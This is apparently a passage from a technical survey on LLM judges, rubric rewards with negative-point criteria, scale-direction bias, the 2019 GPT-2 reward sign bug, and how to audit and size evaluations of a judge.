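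### Would asking for the worse reply help?

Christian and colleagues warn, based on the slopes, that usually asking raters which reply is better may leave reward models less able to distinguish among bad replies. Reward models need this ability to steer a model away from harm. The experiment can't confirm this effect because it varied the user's question and did not change the labels.

In pairwise comparisons, choosing A as better creates the same training example as choosing B as worse, so asking which is worse instead of which is better matters only if raters answer the two questions inconsistently. Christian and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes do. Given a choice between a trip with many attractions and many drawbacks and one with few of either, people tend to pick the first trip both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

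The question matters more when raters choose from a longer list. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts, and modeled the probability of choosing text i as

e^(r_i) ÷ the sum of e^(r) over all four texts

Suppose a reward model gives four texts rewards of 3, 0, 0 and −3, and the rater picks the first as the best. The model's probabilities for that choice were 90.7%, 4.5%, 4.5% and 0.2%. Training lowers the reward of each unchosen text in proportion to its probability, so it lowers each reward of 0 by about 20 times as much as the reward of −3. The model therefore learns little about how bad the worst text is. Asking the rater to pick the worst text instead would concentrate the learning at the bottom of the range.

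### Criteria with negative points

Rubric-based rewards replace the single number with a list of criteria, and a language model decides whether the reply meets each one. Some criteria describe faults, and for these the rubric needs to define whether "met" means that the reply has the fault or avoids it.

HealthBench, whose criteria Bagaria and colleagues reversed for a 7B judge, is an influential example. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes its 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians wrote. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score for a conversation is

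points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

In the study, GPT-4 does the grading and is prompted to answer "true" on a negative criterion only if the fault is present, so a "true" can add or subtract points. GPT-4 also rates harmfulness from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, so a high score is bad on this measure but good on the study's other one.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same range of points for 12,337 criteria about Chinese law. One criterion applies if the reply wrongly ranks a repairer's claim on a car below a mortgage. The judge and three legal experts agreed on 79.4% of verdicts on average, but that figure combines positive and negative criteria, so the judge could be much less accurate on one kind than the other.

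Other developers convert the verdict before adding it to the score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge reports whether the fault is present, and the formula awards the points when it is absent. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a separate prompt for faults, with the answers PRESENT and NOT_PRESENT instead of "met". The code records PRESENT as 0 and NOT_PRESENT as 1. *V-Rubrics* (2026) instead words the criterion as avoiding the fault, so a 1 is always good. Its scoring also cancels the credit for the answer and for all the positive criteria when a fault is confirmed.

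| Rubric | What the criterion describes | Verdict if the fault is present | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | the fault | true | subtracts points |
| *LexRubric* | the fault | met | subtracts points |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | the fault | 1 | withholds points |
| *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* | the fault | PRESENT | recorded as 0 |
| *V-Rubrics* | avoiding the fault | 0 | cancels other credit |

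The wording is harder to follow when the fault is an omission. A reply meets "Fails to advise urgent care" when the advice is missing, and meeting it counts against the reply. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite criteria during training, and the model's prompt includes a warning that "met" triggers the penalty even if the criterion begins with "fails to" or "does not". Making a negative criterion stricter also means that more replies meet it, whereas fewer replies meet a stricter positive one. A model that rewrote both kinds so that fewer replies met them would make the penalties more lenient.

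Under avoidance wording, a judge must read the whole reply to confirm that it avoids dangerous advice, whereas finding one sentence is enough to confirm that a reply advises urgent care. The grading prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) therefore has the judge first decide whether a criterion requires something to be present or absent. If it requires absence, the judge must check the entire reply and report what it looked for. Ruling out a fault under the HealthBench wording also takes a full search, but a judge that skips the search there lets the fault pass by answering "not met", rather than "met" as under avoidance wording.

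### How one misread penalty reverses a ranking

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising urgent care and −8 for recommending a dangerous dose. Replies A and B both advise urgent care, but only A recommends the dose. The last column shows the scores from a grader that marks the second criterion "met" when a reply does not recommend a dangerous dose.

| Reply | Advises urgent care (+5) | Recommends a dangerous dose (−8) | Correct score | Score from the mistaken grader |
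|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 |
| B | yes | no | 5 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

The grader has interpreted both replies correctly, and its explanation could even credit B for avoiding the dose. But the score calculation then penalizes B, so training would make the dangerous recommendation more likely.

If the grader makes this mistake only on a share m of occasions, B's average lead over A is

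8 × (1 − 2m)

A grader that is wrong 10% of the time reduces the lead from 8 to 6.4 points, and at 50% the two replies tie. As with swapped preference labels, occasional mistakes weaken the reward, and it reverses only if the grader is wrong more than half the time.

A grader with a rejection tendency causes a different error. If it answers "not met" to the dose criterion for both replies, each gets 5 points and the penalty has no effect, so the grading is too lenient. If the criterion were instead "avoids recommending a dangerous dose", worth +8, the same tendency would make the grading too strict, because B would not get the 8 points it had earned.

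Converting −8 for the fault into +8 for avoiding it should not change the ranking, because it adds 8 points to every reply. It does change the normalized scores, as a blank reply shows:

| Reply | HealthBench formula | Formula that pays for avoiding faults |
|---|---|---|
| A (advice and dangerous dose) | −3 ÷ 5 = −0.60 | 5 ÷ 13 = 0.38 |
| Blank | 0 ÷ 5 = 0.00 | 8 ÷ 13 = 0.62 |
| B (advice only) | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 | 13 ÷ 13 = 1.00 |

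Both formulas rank the replies in the same order, so the choice of formula would have little effect on a training method that only compares replies to the same prompt. But a developer who keeps every reply that scores above 0.5 would keep the blank reply under the second formula and discard it under the first.

### Pitfalls with mixed wording

*Rubrics as Rewards* shows how easy it is to mix up the two conventions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Criteria about faults, which they call "pitfalls", make up 13.1% of the medical criteria and 14.5% of the scientific ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, which compares the rewards of several replies to the same prompt (here, 16). The judge was gpt-4o-mini, which had some of the largest reversal deficits in Kim and colleagues' audit.

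According to a footnote, the pitfalls describe good behavior, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and meeting one adds to the reward with a weight of 0.9. But in the prompts that generated the rubrics, pitfalls describe bad behavior and have a weight of −1 or −2. The medical prompt required them to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the science prompt gave an example that begins with "Does not mention".

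The paper's two sample rubrics also word their pitfalls in opposite directions. A reply meets the medical pitfall by failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly, and meets the scientific one by *not* making a mistaken assumption about solubility. Both pitfalls have a weight of −1. If a judge takes the wording literally, that weight correctly penalizes the medical omission but also penalizes a reply for avoiding the scientific mistake. A weight of +0.9 would correctly reward avoiding the mistake but would also reward the omission.

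If the training data kept the wording of the medical example, the effect on its reward would be modest. The seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3. A reply that met the six positive criteria and mentioned the risks would not "meet" the pitfall criterion, so it would earn 4.4 ÷ 5.3 = 0.83 instead of 1.

The researchers' most successful version has the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. The judge can then infer from the word "Pitfall" that a criterion describes something bad. However, the prompt also instructs it to give a higher score to a reply that satisfies all the rubrics, which is wrong for a pitfall worded as a fault.

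The trained model scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations whether or not the pitfalls were included in training. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a reply will make, so the pitfalls rarely match actual mistakes. Inconsistent wording is another possible explanation, since pitfalls with opposite effects would partly cancel out. Training with the same pitfalls worded consistently could distinguish between the two explanations, but the ablation only removed the pitfalls.

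Rewriting every criterion so that meeting it is good would avoid mixing positive and negative criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) does this with criteria that describe faults, because its method treats a rubric as a checklist without points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes a similar change in one of its experiments, where a reply has to satisfy a group of criteria together. It treats negative criteria as behaviors that must not occur, since otherwise a reply could satisfy the group only by committing the fault. But a language model's rewrite may not be the exact opposite of the original criterion, and this problem may also have affected the reversed HealthBench criteria.

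### A reversed sign in the code

Rewards can also run backwards when every label and verdict is correct. Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, encountered this in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. They trained it on the reward

R = r − β × log(π ÷ ρ)

where r comes from the reward model, π is the probability that the model in training gives to its text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from natural language, and β sets its strength.

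A code change reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text, which makes sense if the error reversed all of R, because the model would then be rewarded for drifting from the original model. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two errors canceled out for the penalty and left only r reversed, so training favored the text that r scored lowest, while the penalty kept the English fluent.

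The labelers were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model therefore learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a training run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

(A smaller slip survives in the paper itself. The printed formula for the reward model's loss lacks its minus sign, and minimizing it as written would give the labelers' favorite text the lowest reward.)

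The bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the reward for every text, so scoring one clearly good and one clearly bad passage with the full training code would have exposed it. A judge's misreading may affect only criteria with negative points, or only those that begin with "fails to", and it may come and go between runs, so finding it requires testing each kind of criterion on replies with known faults. The remedies also differ, because a better judge would not have fixed the reversed sign. The more accurately a reward model recognizes bad text, the worse the text that a reversed sign will produce. With the mixed pitfalls, the judge and the code can each follow their instructions exactly and still use different meanings of "met".

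The training statistics may not reveal any of these errors. The model learns to increase whatever reward the program calculates, so the average reward rises even when worse answers receive higher rewards.

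## Scoring in both directions and auditing a judge

A developer who doesn't know which direction of a scale to trust can score each reply in both directions and average the two scores. Kim and colleagues call this bidirectional anchor averaging. It usually beats a single score, but two scores in the same direction often do just as well.

### Averaging the two directions

Suppose a judge gives the bleach reply a 4 on the normal five-point scale and a 1 on the reversed one. The 1 converts to a 5 on the normal scale, so the average is 4.5.

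The next table shows a judge that picks a number one point too high whenever the scale has room for it.

| Score the reply deserves | Normal scale | Reversed scale | Reversed, remapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Averaging corrects the three middle scores. The best and worst replies are still half a point off, because the judge can't give a score above 5. Averaging also gives all five replies different scores, while the normal scale alone gives the best two a 5 and the reversed scale alone gives the worst two a 1.

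Averaging does harm if the judge overlooks the reversal, because every reply then averages 3.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, averaging usually improved on a single normal score. Correlation with human ratings rose in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 0.003 to 0.040, and fell by 0.002 in the other. On the benchmarks where one response is known to be better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, stayed the same in two and fell in two. The 95% interval for the gain is entirely above zero in nine of the 14 combinations for correlation and nine of the 21 for accuracy. The four open-weight judges had the clearest gains in accuracy, at 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points on JudgeBench and 2.5 to 3.3 on RewardBench.

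### Two passes against two passes

Averaging has an advantage in this comparison because it uses two judge calls per reply, while the normal score uses one. Kim and colleagues' two-score comparisons for the four open-weight judges remove this advantage on all five benchmarks. These comparisons also showed which direction was more accurate.

The table shows the accuracy advantage of mixing, in percentage points. The first column of results comes from a separate analysis, so its set of responses may differ slightly.

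| Judge and benchmark | Against one normal score | Against two normal scores | Against two reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, RewardBench | 3.1 | 2.84 | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120B, RewardBench | 3.3 | 2.12 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, RewardBench | 2.6 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, RewardBench | 2.5 | 0.21 | −0.49 |
| Gemma-4-31B, JudgeBench | 2.9 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120B, JudgeBench | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
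| Qwen3.5-122B, JudgeBench | 1.5 | −1.26 | −1.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, JudgeBench | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Averaged across these eight rows, the advantage is 2.5 points over one normal score, 0.9 over two normal scores, and 0.1 over two reversed scores.

Mixing clearly beat two normal scores in four of the 20 combinations and clearly lost to them in two. It never clearly beat or lost to two reversed scores.

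Two reversed scores also did better than two normal ones in the four clear wins, and worse in the two clear losses. Mixing may therefore have helped or hurt mainly because it replaced one normal score with a score from a better or worse direction. Three of the wins and both losses came from Gemma, which nearly always gives the same score when it repeats a rating. With such a judge, a developer learns almost nothing new from a second normal pass but does learn something from a reversed one.

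Gemma's results on SummEval also cast some doubt on the 13 gains in correlation. Averaging raised its correlation with human ratings by 0.015 compared with one normal score, but lowered it by 0.0065 compared with two normal scores. Since Gemma's second normal score matches its first 97.7% of the time, these two results should have been similar. Kim and colleagues warn that their analyses differ in how they select responses and handle ties. Averaging also breaks ties, as permuting the options does, and this tie-breaking may account for some of the gains.

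### When the errors cancel

Suppose a reply deserves the score q. Its normal score and its remapped reversed score are

normal = q + b_N + e_N

reversed = q + b_R + e_R

where b is the error that recurs on every run and e is random error that averages zero. The mixed average is off by

(b_N + b_R) ÷ 2 + (e_N + e_R) ÷ 2

The average of two normal scores is off by the recurring error b_N plus the average of two random errors. If the random errors are independent and have the same variance, averaging two scores halves that variance whether both scores are normal or one is reversed. Mixing directions then has no advantage in reducing noise, and can only be more accurate by reducing the recurring error.

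That error can have two parts. Leniency, L, follows the descriptions and raises both scores. A preference for high numbers, H, raises the normal score but lowers the remapped reversed one:

b_N = L + H

b_R = L − H

The average of the two errors is L, so mixing removes the preference for high numbers but leaves the leniency. The errors cancel completely only if L is zero, which means they are equal in size and opposite in sign. Kim and colleagues point out that reversing the scale doesn't guarantee this.

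If L is 0.3 and H is 0.4, the normal score is 0.7 too high, the reversed score is 0.1 too low, and their average is 0.3 too high. A developer would do better with the reversed scale alone. Averaging has a smaller recurring error than either direction alone only if H is more than twice L. Even then, it may not improve accuracy on pairs, because an error that is the same for every reply doesn't change which reply scores higher.

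Running the judge more often doesn't remove L either. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that repeated votes mainly reduce random noise and can't correct errors that a judge makes consistently.

### An audit of one judge

A developer can measure how much a particular judge depends on the direction of its scale as follows:

1. Describe each level of quality in words before assigning numbers. For a yes-or-no question, use exact complements and state in both versions what the judge should answer when the evidence is incomplete.
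2. Write the normal and reversed versions, changing only what depends on the numbers. A rule such as "score 4 or below if there is any flaw" becomes "score 2 or above". If the rubric lists every description, add versions that separate the numbers from the order.
3. Check the polarity by hand. Write down the number that each version should produce for a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one, then run both replies through the complete scoring code.
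4. Run each version twice on the same replies, with the same model version and settings.
5. Remap the reversed scores and calculate the deficit from both directions.
6. Split the results by criterion, and by whether people rated the reply as good or poor.
7. Compare each direction with human labels.
8. Report the direction used, the deficit with its interval, and the repeat agreement in each direction.

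Software can't replace checking the rewritten policies by hand. Weng and colleagues released a program that checks a rewritten policy's length, whether it differs from the original and whether it contains the verdict words, but a policy with its meaning reversed could pass all three checks. Their human annotators rated six aspects of each rewrite before giving an overall opinion, so that the opinion would not influence the ratings.

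The runs should use the same software as the final product. Bellibatlu tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the coherence of summaries, first through direct calls and then inside an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. With the agent program, repeat agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The judge had become less consistent, but the subtraction made it look less sensitive to wording.

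For this reason, Bellibatlu does not interpret results with repeat agreement below 90%. In Kim and colleagues' audit, that rule would exclude every result for gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-27B, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4. The rule also tends to keep results with larger effects. Without it, Bellibatlu's average effect for coherence falls from 18.1 to 15.8 points. An auditor could also report the noisy results and label them as uncertain.

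The auditor must also decide in advance how to count missing scores. Bellibatlu counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement but leaves out refusals, because a judge that refuses has not given a verdict. One Claude Sonnet model refused about a quarter of the calls in a task about medical papers, so the choice to leave out refusals can affect the result considerably.

Human labels can mislead when raters disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that in such cases, comparing a judge with a single pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass people. The auditor should therefore report how well the raters agree and analyze the disputed replies separately.

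Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" for the final report, listing the model version, the date, the number of repeated runs and how the software reads verdicts. The card could also list the scale's direction.

### How many replies to test

The number of replies needed depends on how often the judge's score changes between repeated runs. Suppose that 75% of replies get the same score on every run, and another 5% always get one score on the normal scale and a different one on the reversed scale. For the remaining 20%, the judge is equally likely to give either of two scores, whatever the direction. Repeat agreement is then 0.90 and agreement across directions is 0.85, so the deficit is 5 points.

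Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for comparing two results on the same items:

number of replies = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ deficit²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real deficit at 80%. The variance measures how much the deficit differs from reply to reply.

Two runs in each direction allow four comparisons between a normal and a reversed score. For each reply, the auditor averages the two repeat results (1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch) and subtracts the average of these four comparisons. The 5% of replies with a consistent difference each score 1. Among the replies on which the judge wavers, chance produces a 1 in an eighth of cases, −½ in a quarter and 0 in the rest. The variance is

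0.05 + 0.20 × (1/8 + 1/16) − 0.05² = 0.085

and the audit needs 7.84 × 0.085 ÷ 0.0025, or 267 replies.

| Runs per reply | Comparisons across directions | Replies needed | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal, one reversed | 1 | 463 | 1,389 |
| Two normal, two reversed | 1 | 385 | 1,540 |
| Two normal, two reversed | 4 | 267 | 1,068 |

Under these assumptions, the fourth run is worth adding if the auditor uses all four comparisons. Weng and colleagues' formula gives only 185 cases for a 5-point effect, but it assumes that identical runs differ on 5% of cases instead of 10% and that this rate is known exactly.

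These calculations treat the replies as independent, but replies to the same prompt often share errors. The sample therefore has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results for the same prompt. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for mathematics problems written from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Those values describe whether models solve problems, so they are only a rough guide to a judge's deficit.

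Kim and colleagues' interval for gpt-4o-mini on SummEval is a closer guide. Its width implies a design effect between 1.5 and 3.1, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.01 to 0.05 with about 47 scores per article. If ρ is 0.05, an audit with four replies per prompt has a design effect of 1.15 and needs 308 replies to 77 prompts, or 1,232 judge calls. If ρ were 0.74, the same audit would need 860 replies.

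An audit needs fewer scores if it uses many prompts with a few replies each, rather than a few prompts with many replies. With 47 scores per article and the same ρ of 0.05, the audit would need about 880 scores from only 19 articles. The usual way to calculate confidence intervals, which resamples whole prompts or articles, also becomes unreliable when there are few of them. In Qiu's test with 100 problems from 10 templates, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time.

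The required sample size applies to each criterion separately. An auditor who tests many criteria should also correct for the higher chance of a false alarm, which the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do. Kotawala shows that three common sample-size calculators made for separate samples lead to about half the required size when a user adjusts their output for paired data in an intuitive but incorrect way, for example 515 items instead of 1,028.

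A deficit above zero may still be too small to matter. If the true deficit is 5 points, showing that it exceeds Bellibatlu's two-point threshold means detecting a 3-point gap, which takes 741 independent replies under the same assumptions. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the judge is unaffected. If the interval runs from −1 to 8 points, a 5-point deficit is still plausible.

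### Choosing how to use the judge

After the audit, the developer can keep one direction, average the two, or use disagreements between them to decide which replies a person should check. (Permuting the options and calibrating number preferences correct other biases, and internal readouts require access to the model.)

| Choice | Judge calls per reply | Human work | Tested for scale direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
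| One direction, chosen on human labels | 1 | Labels for a trial sample | Partly |
| One direction, scored twice and averaged | 2 | None, if the direction is already set | Yes |
| Both directions averaged | 2 | None | Yes |
| Disagreements sent to a person | 2 | A check of each disagreement | No |

Scoring in one direction takes the least computation once the developer has picked the direction. Kim and colleagues found in their control that the better direction varies with the judge and the task, but they did not choose a direction on one set of replies and test it on another. If the two directions differ in accuracy by 2 percentage points, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of pairs, detecting the difference takes about 1,950 labeled pairs. A developer with 200 labeled pairs can rule out a very bad direction but can't reliably find the slightly better one.

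Averaging both directions makes sense when the developer has no labels and can afford a second call, because it avoids relying entirely on the worse direction. If the judge's main problem is noise, repeating one version of the prompt may be simpler. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight scores in a single call and averages them, which requires a temperature above 0. A reversed prompt needs a separate call.

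The evidence for sending disagreements to a person comes from other kinds of prompt changes. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (*SCOPE*, 2026) had four open models compare pairs of answers in both orders. They averaged each model's probability for an answer over the two orders and withheld the verdict if the average was too close to 50%. They used human labels to set the cutoff so that at most 10% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong on average. On MT-Bench, this lowered Llama 3.1 70B's error rate from 24.5% to 9.8%, but kept only 54.3% of its verdicts and 24.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

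The size of the gap between the two results seems to matter more than whether they match. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, averaging the judge's probability across both orders always identified errors better than using its probability from one order, but checking whether the two orders gave the same result never did. With a reversed scale, a developer could similarly start by checking the replies whose two scores are furthest apart.

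*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested paraphrased prompts and dropped the items on which no score won more than half the votes. On one dataset, the correlation with human scores was 0.63 for the remaining items, compared with 0.54 when the judge's scores were averaged for every item. Part of this gain may come from dropping difficult items. On another dataset, the correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.51 when the researchers put the dropped items back with averaged scores.

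A person who checks every disagreement may have to read many replies. The scores from the two directions differed in 19% of cases for Gemma on SummEval and 48% for Qwen3.5-27B on MT-Bench. Much of the Qwen figure is noise, since its scores differed in 36% of cases even when the prompts were identical. Checking only the replies whose scores differ by two points or more would reduce the work. But comparing the two scores can't detect an error that both directions share, such as leniency, so the person should also check a random sample of the replies on which the scores agree.
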